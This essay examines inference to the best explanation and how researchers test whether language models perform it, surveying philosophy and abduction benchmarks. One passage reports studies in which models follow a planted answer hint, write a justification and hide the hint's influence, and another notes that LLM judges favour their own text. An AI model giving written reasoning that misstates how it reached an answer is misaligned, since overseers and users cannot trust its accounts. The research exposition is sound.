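# Testing whether language models perform inference to the best explanation

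## The basic idea of inference to the best explanation

Inference to the best explanation (IBE) means accepting a hypothesis because it would explain the evidence better than the available rivals. Physicians use it to infer diseases from symptoms, and two astronomers used it to infer the existence of an unseen planet, Neptune, from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Language models now also offer diagnoses and scientific hypotheses, often in prose that reads like IBE. To test whether they are performing IBE, we first need to know what it consists of.

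*Abduction* (2011), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an everyday example. A tenant walks into a shared kitchen one morning and finds a used plate and cup, breadcrumbs, butter, a jar of jam and an empty milk carton. A house-mate may have had a snack in the night and gone back to bed without tidying up, a burglar may have stopped to eat, or a house-mate may have laid everything out as a practical joke, to make it look as if someone had eaten. The tenant settles on the first explanation because the other two seem contrived. To extend the example, suppose the tenant then finds that the seal on the jam is unbroken and that the milk is in a jug at the back of the fridge. The practical joke is now the better explanation, so the tenant no longer believes that a house-mate had a snack.

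Philosophers call this kind of inference *abduction*. It differs from deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion and no further premise can undo it. The crumbs did not guarantee the tenant's conclusion, and the jam jar undermined it. Abduction also differs from induction in the narrow sense, which rests on frequencies alone: 96 per cent of Flemish college students speak both Dutch and French, Louise is one of these students, so Louise speaks both. New facts can overturn either kind of inference, but on the encyclopedia's account only abduction appeals to explanation, though it may also use statistics. The tenant could have reasoned inductively from a diary, without asking what would explain the mess. If a night-time snack lay behind nine of the last ten messy tables, one probably lies behind this one. The diary leads to the same answer here as comparing explanations does,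 so a reasoner's answers may not show which kind of inference it used.

### From Peirce's schema to Lipton's two stages

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) coined the word "abduction". The schema he gave for it, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* discusses, runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
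3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

All three kitchen stories fit the schema. Each would make the messy table a matter of course, so the schema gives reason to suspect each of them, although at most one is the whole truth. *Abductive Reasoning in Science* (Dellsén, 2024) makes the same point with an older dispute. A flame dies in a vacuum, and two incompatible theories make this unsurprising. Lavoisier's theory says that burning uses up oxygen, while the earlier theory says that burning releases a substance called phlogiston into the surrounding air. Most scholars conclude that Peirce was describing how people form hypotheses, not how they decide which to believe. Harry Frankfurt pointed out a problem with even that reading in 1958. The hypothesis A already appears in the schema's second line, so anyone who uses the schema must have thought of A beforehand. Today "abduction"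 is mostly a synonym for IBE, and forming hypotheses is called *generation*.

Gilbert Harman added the missing comparison between hypotheses, and introduced the modern name, in *The inference to the best explanation* (1965). In Harman's version, one infers that a hypothesis is true from the premise that it would explain the evidence better than any other hypothesis would. The claim that a housemate had a snack and that Mars has two moons predicts the crumbs exactly as well as the claim that the housemate had a snack. If we consider only successful prediction, the crumbs therefore have to count in favour of the combined claim. Dellsén argues that Harman's version lets us reject the combined claim because it is less simple and more ad hoc than the snack claim alone.

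Peter Lipton asked where the rival explanations come from, a question Harman had not raised, and divided the inference into two stages. The reasoner first produces a limited set of competing explanations (generation), then accepts the best of them (selection). Cabrera, in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, describes the stages as two filters. The first uses background knowledge to reduce the endless possible explanations to a few serious ones, and the second compares those. In the tenant example, the first filter rules out a visit from aliens, so the tenant never compares it with the snack.

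Research on language models also uses this division. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of abduction in language models, adopted it after finding no agreed definition of abduction in the field. Some studies have a model pick from a fixed list of explanations, while others have it write an explanation in free text. Both kinds call the task abductive reasoning, though the first doesn't test generation.

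### The textbook rule

Textbooks summarize this as one rule: given evidence E and candidate explanations H1 to Hn, infer that the candidate that best explains E is true. Philosophers have disputed nearly every part of this rule.

A *candidate* has to be an explanation, and there are more than half a dozen theories of what an explanation is. On Carl Hempel's theory, to explain a fact is to deduce it from premises that include a law of nature. "A house-mate was hungry" cites no law, so the snack would be ruled out before any candidates were compared. As Cabrera observes, Neptune would be ruled out too, and it is a stock example of IBE at its best. Theories on which explanations cite causes would admit both but exclude explanations that are not causal. Lipton answered that people can be guided by explanation without a theory of it, much as they speak by a grammar they could not write down. Cabrera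 doubts that the rule needs such a theory at all. The list of candidates also may not contain the truth, so the best candidate may be the best of what Bas van Fraassen called a bad lot.

Even E poses a problem, since some facts need no explanation, including some improbable ones. For example, a particular person's lottery win is very improbable, but it needs no explanation because somebody had to win.

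For *best*, most authors offer a list of explanatory virtues, features that are said to make an explanation good. The lists differ, but these recur:

- **Scope:** how many different phenomena the hypothesis would explain.
- **Simplicity**, or parsimony: how few new things it asks one to believe in.
- **Unification:** how far it ties together facts that had seemed unrelated.
- **Coherence:** how well it fits what one already takes oneself to know.
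- **Precision:** how exactly it accounts for the evidence.
- **Mechanism:** how much it reveals of the process that produced the evidence.
- **Analogy:** how closely it resembles explanations already established elsewhere.
- **Not being ad hoc:** how little it contains that is there only to fit the evidence.

In the kitchen example, the virtues at first support the same story but later conflict. The snack needs only one hungry person, while the burglary needs an intruder and the joke needs a motive and a plan. Once the sealed jar and the jug turn up, the joke gains in scope because it explains them, while the snack has to treat them as accidents. The snack is still the simpler story. The tenant must therefore judge how much better one story does on each virtue, as well as which story does better. Dellsén draws this lesson from Samir Okasha's work on choosing between theories. It is also not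 obvious that every virtue bears on truth. Being easy to test, for example, makes a hypothesis convenient but no more likely to be true.

Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, distinguished two senses of "best". The best explanation might be the likeliest, the one most probably true, or the "loveliest", the one that would give the most understanding if it were true. An explanation can be likely without being lovely. For example, saying that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is almost certainly correct but explains almost nothing. Lipton thought IBE had to mean inference to the loveliest explanation. Saying that scientists infer the likeliest hypothesis may be true, but it doesn't explain how they judge which hypothesis is likeliest. The substantial claim is that people use loveliness as a guide to likeliness.

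Lipton set out what is needed to defend the claim that people use an explanation's loveliness to judge how likely it is. A defender must say what makes an explanation lovely and show that lovely explanations are also the ones people judge likely. The hardest part is showing that loveliness guides these judgments, because a critic can accept the match and still hold that people judge on other grounds that happen to favour lovely explanations. The same doubt applies to any language model that reliably picks the good explanation.

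Katrina Elliott raises another objection, this one to loveliness itself. We could explain why light reaches the earth from immensely distant stars by supposing either that the universe is about 13.8 billion years old and light has always travelled at one speed, or that the universe is under 10,000 years old and light used to be much faster. Each hypothesis, if true, would make the starlight fully understandable, so loveliness gives no reason to prefer either. The list of virtues favours the old universe, because the young one conflicts with background knowledge and needs a changing speed of light tuned to fit. Dellsén sides with the list, partly because Lipton never said what it means for one hypothesis to give more understanding than another.

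The last disputed word is *infer*. Many philosophers would conclude only that the best explanation is probably or approximately true. Others add the condition that the best explanation must also be good enough. Lipton wanted this condition because scientists sometimes accept none of the available hypotheses. Theo Kuipers weakened the conclusion to match the premise, so that if H explains E better than its rivals, we may infer only that H is closer to the truth than they are. Still others think the reasoning ends in a probability distribution over the hypotheses rather than in accepting one of them.

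### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The *prior* is the probability of a hypothesis before the evidence comes in. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The *posterior* is the probability of the hypothesis once the evidence is in, and Bayes' theorem gives it:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that out of 10,000 mornings, 2,000 follow a night-time snack, 10 a burglary and 10 a practical joke. A snack leaves the table in this state three times in ten, a burglary once in ten and a joke nine times in ten. On all other mornings the table is clean. The table is therefore messy on 600 + 1 + 9 = 610 mornings. A snack caused the mess on 600 of them, so the posterior probability of a snack is 600/610, or about 98 per cent.

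The sealed jar and the jug require a second round. Suppose they turn up together after one in a thousand snacks or burglaries, and after half of all jokes.

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of the messy table | Posterior | Posterior after jar and jug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snack | 20% | 30% | 98.4% | 11.8% |
| Practical joke | 0.1% | 90% | 1.5% | 88.2% |
| Burglar | 0.1% | 10% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

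The joke had the highest likelihood from the start, because it made the messy table more expected than the snack did. It was still an improbable explanation, since such jokes are rare. A reasoner who considers only how well an explanation fits the evidence will wrongly favor explanations like the joke.

The least reliable part of the calculation is P(E), here 610 in 10,000. Calculating it means adding up the probabilities of every way the table could have come to look like that, including explanations nobody has thought of, and Dellsén doubts that anyone can do this reliably in science. The ratio between two candidates, 600 to 9, can be calculated without this sum. Dellsén therefore holds that IBE in its standard form supports conclusions of the form "this is more probable than that", which are often enough to decide what to investigate next. Whether IBE agrees with Bayes' rule in general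 is disputed.

### What language models bring to the test

Language models learn from data rather than from rules of inference written by developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model on billions or trillions of examples of text and other data, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's internal connections whenever it makes mistakes. Further training rewards the outputs that developers want. Whether a model trained this way performs anything like IBE is an empirical question. The training text complicates the answer because the kitchen table example appears in a free online encyclopedia, and a model may produce "midnight snack" only because the phrase followed that description in its training data.

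A model can give different answers to the same prompt because most systems choose their words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A tester can sample many answers to one question and treat them as the model's list of candidates. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) found that a higher temperature could widen the range of valid results across a set of answers, even while it made individual answers worse. It also found that showing the model its earlier attempts and asking for something different did not reliably help.

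Many current models also write out steps, called a chain of thought or written reasoning, before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without written reasoning answered "sugar cube" and defended it line by line. A model with written reasoning listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared how well each fitted, and chose the coffee bean. The written steps follow Lipton's two stages of generating candidate explanations and then selecting among them.

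But the written steps may not have produced the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers added a remark such as "the answer is C" to the question. Models usually chose C, wrote out a justification for it and almost never mentioned the remark, though without it they would often have chosen differently. In a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4, an analysis of the model's internal computation showed it working backwards from the 4 to a convenient intermediate value. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reviews research in which models trained to reason with reinforcement learning mentioned using such hints less than 20 per cent of the time. The paper itself finds that how far the answer depends on the written steps varies with the difficulty of the task.

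Free-text explanations need grading, and human graders are slow and expensive. Researchers often use an LLM judge instead, which is a second language model that grades the first one's answers against a set of criteria. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites over 80 per cent agreement between strong judges and human preferences on general chat tasks, but also cites known faults. Judges favour text they generated themselves, and when they compare two answers, the order of presentation can sway them. Agreement figures also make judges look better than they are, because some agreement is due to chance. Two graders who each pass nine answers in ten at random will agree 82 per cent of the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judge models and found that raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than chance-corrected agreement for every model. Judges that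 gave the same verdict when asked twice often had a strong bias towards the answer in one position.

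## What would count as a language model performing this inference

Suppose a tester describes the kitchen table to a language model, and the model answers that a house-mate had a snack in the night. Someone who then says "the model performed IBE" could be making any of four claims, each more specific than the last about how the model produced its answer.

| Claim | What would support it | What would refute it |
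|---|---|---|
| The model gives the right explanation. | Across many cases with known answers, it is right far more often than a guesser. | It does no better than a guesser. |
| Its answer depends on the evidence. | The answer changes when the tester reverses an important piece of evidence, and stays the same when only the wording changes. | The answer stays the same whatever the evidence. |
| Its choice depends on explanatory quality. | The choice follows differences in scope, simplicity and so on, while the tester keeps length, familiarity and prior probability equal. | Once those are equal, differences in quality have no effect on the choice. |
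| Its internal process compares rivals. | Measurements inside the model find representations of several candidates, and altering them changes the choice. | The model reaches its answer without representing any rival, or altering the representations changes nothing. |

A model can satisfy one of these claims but not the next. A model that had memorised the encyclopedia's example would correctly answer "snack", but would keep giving that answer after the tester mentioned the sealed jar. One that used only the frequencies in the tenant's diary would respond to evidence without considering what explained it. A model might also favour good explanations because training had linked this kind of evidence directly to them, without ever representing alternatives such as the burglar or the joker.

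A single run cannot show that an answer depends on the evidence, and reversing the evidence is a better check than deleting it. In the invented figures given earlier, snacks are 200 times as common as burglaries or practical jokes, so a careful reasoner who had to pick one of the three would say "snack" without hearing anything about the table.

An inference can count as IBE even if its conclusion is wrong. The tenant reasoned well from the crumbs to the snack, though the sealed jar later pointed to a joke. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) suggests that language models may systematically make this kind of mistake. It argues that training on what people find compelling favours explanations that are lovely, in Lipton's sense, over ones that are likely. Such a model would choose by explanatory quality and often be wrong. But developers also reward models for answers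 that a program can verify, as Kempt and Lavie explain in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* (2026).

Evidence of an internal comparison is the hardest to get. Written reasoning that lists three candidates and picks one is not enough, because the written steps may not have produced the answer. According to Salimi and colleagues' survey of work up to February 2026, it is largely unknown how models represent and compare competing hypotheses, and which parts of the network are active when they generate hypotheses and when they evaluate them.

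### The argument from "abductive appearance"

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that current models reason abductively. A model learns from its training text how probable each next word is, given the words before it, and then uses those probabilities to produce an answer one word at a time. They argue that nothing in this process tests a hypothesis or refers to the world. In their view, the output resembles IBE because the encyclopedia articles, question-and-answer forums and scientific papers in the training text often set out some evidence and then explain it, and the model reproduces that pattern, including the word "because". They describe this as a stochastic core (one governed by chance) with an abductive appearance.

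Floridi and colleagues give the example of a user who asks why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery, then thickened engine oil, and concludes that "based on your description" the battery is the most likely cause, although the user has described nothing except the cold. They regard this conclusion as a conversational move that the model has learned, because people often end with the most likely cause. They also contrast a person who sees smoke and infers that there is a fire with a model that receives the word "smoke" and predicts the word "fire". They grant that such associations contain enough causal knowledge to answer many questions correctly.

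They also predict an error they call over-abduction. A model tends to offer an explanation even when a person could say there is too little evidence, because the model's task is to produce a plausible continuation. This would violate Lipton's condition that the best explanation must also be good enough. A tester can check for the error by including cases in which no candidate explanation deserves acceptance.

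On the paper's argument, high scores do not show that a model performs this inference. A model may beat people at a puzzle because it saw many similar ones in training, and then fail when the format changes. This part of the argument can be tested, but the evidence for it is dated. The paper's dialogues are invented illustrations, and the failures it describes in most detail are those of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

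Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, gives a similar view a mathematical form. Højer treats a model as a function κ that takes a text x and returns a probability distribution κ(· | x) over the next word. Let t be a rewording that leaves the logic of the text unchanged, such as mentioning the breadcrumbs before the plate. The model is approximately invariant if, for every such rewording,

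V(κ(· | x), κ(· | t(x))) ≤ ε

Here V is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any set of next words, and ε is a small number. Training rewards a model for predicting text and does not enforce invariance, so Højer expects whatever invariance a model has to reflect regularities in its data. The measure is useful for testing, but it covers only half of what dependence on evidence requires, because a model that answered "snack" to everything would get a perfect score. Højer adds that a good score would show only that the function is stable, not that the model reasons. On that view, no pattern of answers could settle whether a model reasons.

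### The functional reply

A functionalist replies that the definition of IBE doesn't mention what the reasoner is made of, so a system that chooses as IBE requires across new cases performs IBE, whatever its mechanism. Kempt and Lavie defend this view for reasoning in general. They take reasoning to be the ability to solve problems or produce new information, and hold that it can be purely behavioural. They point out that people also often use shortcuts learned by imitation, without grasping the principle behind them. They concede that models' reasoning is brittle, since one wrong step can spoil everything after it.

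One of Floridi and colleagues' own examples supports the functionalist. They say that a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables linked by probabilities, is "effectively performing IBE" when it computes the most probable explanation of a patient's symptoms. Such a network doesn't understand illness, so being a statistical mechanism without understanding can't be enough to disqualify a language model. They could reply that the network has variables that stand for diseases, while a language model has only probabilities of words. But a language model might also represent diseases internally, and we can't tell whether it does from the fact that it writes one word at a time.

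The functional reply depends heavily on the words "across new cases". *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) found that models did worse on altered versions of familiar tasks, even when they could still do the altered versions. In an altered drawing task, for example, GPT-3.5 wrote many more programs with invalid syntax. Giving the models worked examples narrowed the gap but didn't close it. These are old models, but a tester who uses only familiar cases still cannot tell reasoning from memory. A drop in performance does not prove that a model isn't reasoning, however, because people may also do worse under unfamiliar conditions.

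Functionalists disagree about how much a system's internal make-up matters to whether it has beliefs and desires. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes two positions in its discussion of AI agents. Narrow dispositionalists consider only how a system is disposed to behave and think. Psychofunctionalists also consider its internal make-up, and may deny that a system built very differently from a human has beliefs and desires. If we extend this distinction to IBE, a narrow dispositionalist could accept the right pattern of choices as sufficient, while a psychofunctionalist would also want evidence that the model compares explanations internally.

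### Whether there is one inference to perform

Norton (2018), in *Inference to the Best Explanation: The General Account*, doubts that IBE is a definite kind of inference, though both sides of this dispute assume it is. He argues that "explanation" covers several notions with no common core, so these inferences get their strength from background facts that differ from case to case, not from explanation itself. If we know only that a hypothesis is the best explanation of some evidence, he says, we cannot tell whether to infer it.

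Norton finds a loose pattern in the good cases of inference to the best explanation. The favoured hypothesis fits the evidence, while each rival either contradicts the evidence or needs further assumptions that no evidence supports, which Norton calls an "evidential debt". The scientist then assumes that no other hypothesis would do better. This last step is the weakest, and scientists often leave it unstated.

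Lipton's main example of inference to the best explanation is Ignaz Semmelweis's work on childbed fever in the 1840s. The disease was killing many more women in one division of a Vienna maternity hospital than in the other. Semmelweis realised that doctors and students in the deadlier division were delivering babies after performing autopsies. When he made them disinfect their hands, the difference in deaths disappeared. Norton replies that Semmelweis used John Stuart Mill's method of difference, looking for the one circumstance that differed between the divisions and removing it, and that his argument doesn't depend on explanation.

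The kitchen table example would not persuade Norton either. He distrusts examples about human action because the right explanation is usually obvious and has no serious competitor. When there is a bootprint in the snow, for example, nobody seriously supposes that the snow happened to settle in that shape. In science, by contrast, most of the work goes into showing that rival explanations fail.

In *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, Woodward (2024) calls this work "inference to the only explanation". The scientist assumes that some explanation exists, lists the possible ones, and looks for further evidence that rules out all but one. Woodward's examples include J. J. Thomson's argument that cathode rays are negatively charged particles. Electric and magnetic forces deflect the rays just as they would deflect such particles, and Thomson wrote that he could "see no escape from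 the conclusion". Igor Douven reads this as IBE, but Woodward thinks the wording suggests elimination.

A defender of IBE can answer that having an evidential debt is much the same as being ad hoc, which already counts as an explanatory vice. Norton partly concedes this, since he allows that someone might call his two kinds of failure a thin account of explanation. Woodward's thesis is about how scientists ought to reason. He grants that people sometimes reason by IBE, and suggests that conspiracy theorists may do so. So even if Woodward is right, a language model might still perform IBE, and the question would be whether it should.

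A model can therefore succeed by eliminating rival explanations, without weighing any explanatory virtues. A tester can't distinguish the two methods with the kitchen example, because the sealed jar counts so heavily against anyone having eaten the jam that a model could cross out the snack and the burglar and be left with the joke.

One of Woodward's cases, in which two things are correlated, distinguishes weighing virtues such as simplicity from reasoning by elimination. Suppose, for example, that people who take a certain supplement sleep better. Either the supplement improves sleep, or a third factor, such as income, affects both supplement use and sleep. The direct explanation is simpler because it needs one causal link instead of two, so a reasoner who weighs simplicity will lean towards it. A reasoner who works by elimination will leave the matter open and ask for a randomised experiment,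 which would make a hidden common cause very unlikely. If the experiment then shows that the supplement works, both reasoners will accept the direct explanation, and a tester won't be able to tell from their final answers how they reached it. The tester therefore has to decide beforehand whether the test measures elimination or the weighing of virtues. A model that declines to choose before the experiment would fail a test of preference for simplicity, although by Woodward's standards it has reasoned correctly.

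### What researchers call abduction

In their survey, Salimi and colleagues define abduction by Lipton's two stages, generation and selection, but leave open how a model carries out each one. The process starts from an observation, ideally one that is surprising given the model's prior knowledge. The model may then generate a hypothesis by inventing one or by recalling a familiar one, and it may select among hypotheses by explanatory virtues or by other methods. A model that recalls a stock explanation and then eliminates its rivals therefore performs abduction by this definition. They also warn that higher accuracy does not show that a model has learned to reason abductively, because accuracy does not measure how the model reached its answer.

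The survey found that researchers use "abduction" for more than picking an explanation from a list or writing one. In some studies the model judges a single proposed cause, and in others it supplies a missing fact or rule that would make a conclusion follow in a formal system. Other researchers equate abduction with IBE and score explanations for parsimony and coherence. Closely related work goes by other names, such as "clinical reasoning" in medicine and "debugging" in software. WHODUNIT describes its benchmark, in which models identify the culprit in a mystery, as a test of deduction.

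These differences make results hard to compare. Salimi and colleagues cite a review that found abduction easier for language models than deduction or induction, and a study in which models were good at deduction but often struggled with abduction. When they pooled results from three studies, median accuracy was 42.5 per cent for abduction, about 80 per cent for deduction and 28.8 per cent for induction, with the lowest abduction scores close to zero. Few of the experiments tested the same models under the same conditions, so the medians are weak evidence about which kind of reasoning is harder.

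In *AbductionBench*, a later benchmark, Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani (2026) treat generating an explanation, choosing among explanations, revising them and deciding what evidence to seek next as separate tasks. They recommend judging how a model uses evidence as well as whether its final answer is correct. In the task that presented evidence piece by piece, models rarely revised their first hypothesis.

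## Choosing the test cases

The kitchen table example may be in a model's training text, so a tester needs many cases that don't appear there. The tester must also decide whether the model will pick an explanation from a list or write its own, and whether to give it all the evidence at the start.

### Natural stories or invented worlds

Stories about ordinary life test knowledge and reasoning together. A model has to know that burglars rarely stop to eat to judge that a snack is a better explanation than a burglar. Physicians and detectives also rely on background knowledge, so these cases resemble the work people want models to do. But a model can fail a case because it lacks a fact, or pass because it remembers the solution.

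Memorisation is a particular worry with detective stories. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 191 short mysteries from a public website that had been running for about 14 years. *Watson & Holmes* (Leelawat and Griffin, 2026) warns that models may have seen these puzzles in training, and raises the same worry about WHODUNIT, which uses published fiction by Agatha Christie, Arthur Conan Doyle and others. GPT-4o named the culprit in 84 per cent of the WHODUNIT stories, and its score fell by only one to three points when the testers changed details such as the characters' names. Leelawat and Griffin take the drop as a sign that the model knew the originals. The size of the drop does not show how far the model relied on memory, since a model could recognise a famous plot under new names.

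If the test cases describe an invented world, a model cannot rely on memorised answers. INABHYD and ProteinWorld both use rules about things that do not exist. Testers can generate new cases of this kind at will, and a program can often check the answers. ProofWriter and AbductionRules are older tests built on artificial sets of rules, in which a model must supply the missing fact that would make a conclusion follow.

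Success in an artificial world may not carry over to real problems. It does not even carry over reliably from one set of rules to another. When Salimi and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on these two tests, it solved 99.6 per cent of the AbductionRules cases but 21.5 per cent of the ProofWriter ones. They suspect that scoring explains part of the gap, because a ProofWriter problem can have several acceptable missing facts.

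Leelawat and Griffin kept natural stories but reduced the risk of memorised answers by using the printed cases of a commercial detective game, whose texts are not available online. This protection lasts only until someone posts them. The model reads an introduction, visits about 15 locations in any order, and answers the case's questions in its own words after each visit. The eleven cases contain 37 questions. Over nine months of 2025, model performance rose from the bottom quarter of the human comparison group to about the top 5 per cent. That group was five computer science undergraduates, so the percentiles are rough. Models still did worse on the longer cases.

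### Offered options or free answers

Test cases with a fixed list of options are easy to score. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (Bhagavatula, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) uses this format in ART, a collection of about 20,000 everyday situations. Each item gives an earlier observation, a later one, and two hypotheses about what happened in between. In the paper's example, Carl goes to a shop, desperate for flour tortillas, and leaves very frustrated. One hypothesis is that the cashier was rude, and the other is that the shop had corn tortillas but no flour ones. The second is the better explanation because Carl went there for flour tortillas. A model that considered only the ending might well choose the rude cashier, since rudeness would frustrate any shopper.

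Bhagavatula and colleagues define the right answer as the hypothesis h that is more probable given both observations, O1 and O2. By Bayes' rule,

P(h | O1, O2) ∝ P(O2 | h, O1) × P(h | O1)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". ART therefore asks for the likeliest explanation in Lipton's sense, and a high score does not show that a model used loveliness to find it.

The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. For ART, crowdworkers wrote plausible hypotheses, and others then changed up to five words to make each one implausible. A filtering program kept the pairs that were hard for BERT, an early language model, to tell apart. This cut BERT's accuracy from over 88 per cent to about 69. A version of BERT given only the two hypotheses still chose correctly 59.5 per cent of the time, against about 50 per cent for guessing. Adding the second observation raised this to 66.6 per cent, and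 adding the first, the one that decides Carl's case, raised it only about two points more.

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) contains 21,324 two-option questions about cause and effect. In one, Tom holds a copper block in his hand and heats it over a fire, and the options are that his fingers feel burnt immediately or that the block stays the same. This question asks for an effect, so answering it takes prediction rather than explanation. Each question was randomly assigned to ask for a cause or an effect, so a tester interested in IBE should separate the two kinds.

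The *True Detective* mysteries are much longer, at about 1,200 words, and usually offer four or five suspects. In one of the shorter ones, Karen hides a golden egg behind an old oak at the far left of a field, and five children hunt for it:

- Cole stays at the shrubs in the middle.
- Rachel goes to a rock pile further right.
- Justin spends the whole hour in a sand pit in the far right corner.
- Anna has found only a few eggs near the end, and then keeps close to one of the mothers.
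- Lizzie gets a warning about dead branches on the oak.

Karen concludes that Lizzie has the egg, because nobody else was near the tree. She reaches this answer by elimination, without weighing explanatory virtues. Of 1,871 visitors to the website, 60.8 per cent got it right on their first attempt.

Visitors solved 47 per cent of the mysteries on average, and the ten best solvers 80 to 90 per cent. Del and Fishel acknowledge that some puzzles may be badly posed. Even when they gave GPT-4 the mystery writer's account of the solution, it picked the intended suspect only 83 per cent of the time.

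ART, e-CARE and *True Detective* all include the intended answer among the options, so they don't test whether a model can detect a bad lot, a set of options that doesn't contain the right explanation. Free answers make the model generate explanations itself, but they are harder to grade because a good explanation may differ from the one in the answer key. For example, if the question is why Carl is frustrated, a model could answer that he left his wallet at home, which would explain his frustration even if the key gives a different reason.

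### All at once, in instalments or on request

Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani distinguish three ways of delivering evidence. In *static* delivery, as in ART, the model receives all the evidence at the start. In *passive* delivery, the evidence arrives in a fixed order, and the model can revise its answer after each piece. In *interactive* delivery, the model's questions or actions determine what evidence it receives next. Passive delivery tests revision without also testing the model's choice of questions.

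A clinical interview is interactive. Chiu, Pitis and van der Schaar (2025), in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, modelled theirs, called VivaBench, on the oral examinations that medical students take:

1. An examiner program gives a short description of a patient.
2. The model asks about the patient's history and requests physical examinations.
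3. It gives a provisional diagnosis and states its confidence.
4. It orders laboratory tests and scans.
5. It gives a final diagnosis.

The examiner reveals only what the model asks for. If the model orders a standard blood test that the case record does not mention, the examiner returns a normal result, so that the model gets no clues from what the record omits. In one published example, two models start from the same description, but one asks too few targeted questions and misses a heart attack that the other finds.

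Chiu and colleagues also gave the models the full case record at once. Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-choice diagnosis was then exactly right in 69 per cent of cases, compared with 17 per cent at the provisional stage of the interview and 35 per cent at the end. All five other models also did much worse in the interview. Without the full-record run, a low score might only have meant that a model lacked knowledge of the disease. The cases come from published medical reports, so some may be in the models' training data, but that would help in both runs and does not readily explain the gap.

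Some models stuck with their first hypothesis or stopped asking questions too soon, while others ordered too many tests or overlooked dangerous conditions. These errors need different remedies, but a single accuracy figure would not distinguish them.

### AbductionBench

In AbductionBench, Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani used one procedure to test eight language models on 27 datasets. The datasets cover ten fields, including everyday events, medicine, formal logic and computer failures. Twenty-one are static, five interactive and one passive. The models were GPT-5.6-Luna, Gemini-3.8-Flash, three Gemma models and three Qwen models, and each worked on 50 records from each dataset. On static tasks, each model answered every question three times directly and three times with written reasoning. On the other tasks, it went through each record once, without written reasoning.

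Programs scored the multiple-choice answers and some of the formal ones. An LLM judge, gpt-oss-120b, graded most free-text answers on whether they named the same explanation as the reference, with no partial credit. With 50 records, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 14 points either way, so small differences between models are weak evidence that one is better. The ± figures in the published results measure only how much a model's score varied when it answered the same records again, so they do not include this margin.

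Models did far better at choosing an explanation than at producing one. Average accuracy fell from 84.5 to 38.2 per cent on ART and from 82.8 to 47.5 per cent on e-CARE. Neither drop measures only the difficulty of producing an explanation. On ART, the judge was instructed to reject any explanation that named a different cause from the reference, so the answer about Carl's wallet would score zero. Salimi and colleagues had instead checked whether each explanation was valid for the task, and GPT-5.4 passed 94 per cent of the time. On e-CARE, models choose a cause or an effect in the first task, but in the second they have to explain why a given cause has its effect, for example by saying that copper conducts heat well.

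DDXPlus, a medical dataset, allows a fairer comparison because Salimi and colleagues used the same measure for both tasks. The right diagnosis was among GPT-5.4's top three in 98.7 per cent of cases when it ranked diagnoses from a list, and in 63 per cent when it had to write its own three. Producing the right candidate therefore seems harder than recognising it.

When models could select more than one option, their accuracy at choosing also fell, by 10.6 points on average and by 27.7 points for Qwen-3.5-2B, the smallest Qwen model. Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani suggest that this format requires models to judge each hypothesis reliably on its own, whereas single choice only requires them to rank the hypotheses. Lipton's condition that the best explanation must also be good enough requires the same kind of judgement.

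Written reasoning helped on some tasks and hurt on others:

| Task | Model | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR: formal logic | Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter: missing facts | Gemma-4-E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| MedCaseReasoning: diagnosis | Qwen-3.5-4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism: materials science | GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| UNcommonsense: unusual everyday events | Qwen-3.5-2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |
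| UniADILR: hypotheses under logical constraints | Gemma-4-E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |

The gains came mostly on tasks where the model had to chain premises or findings together, and the losses came mostly on tasks where it had to propose a hypothesis more freely. The Qwen figures may be misleading, because these models often failed to complete the written-reasoning format and the scores cover only the answers they completed.

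Accuracy also varied with the length of the reasoning. On long inputs, GPT-5.6-Luna scored 27.5 per cent when it answered directly, 85.8 per cent when it wrote three or four steps, and 33.3 per cent when it wrote eight. Harder cases probably lead to longer reasoning, so the drop at eight steps does not show that extra steps cause errors.

For comparison, Salimi and Doagoye Tehrani ran Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. It scored 88 per cent on e-CARE and 86.7 per cent on ART, close to the best language models. On *True Detective* it scored 36 per cent, while the best language model scored 73.3 per cent. A system can evidently do well on the short tests without writing an explanation, although nobody outside the company knows how Jev reaches its choices.

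#### Revising and asking

In the passive dataset, AthenaBench, the model has to identify which group of hackers carried out an attack. Each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence, which arrive over four to six turns, and the model names one group after every turn. In 78.5 per cent of the 400 episodes, it named the same group throughout. It went from a wrong first answer to a right final one in seven episodes, and from right to wrong in two.

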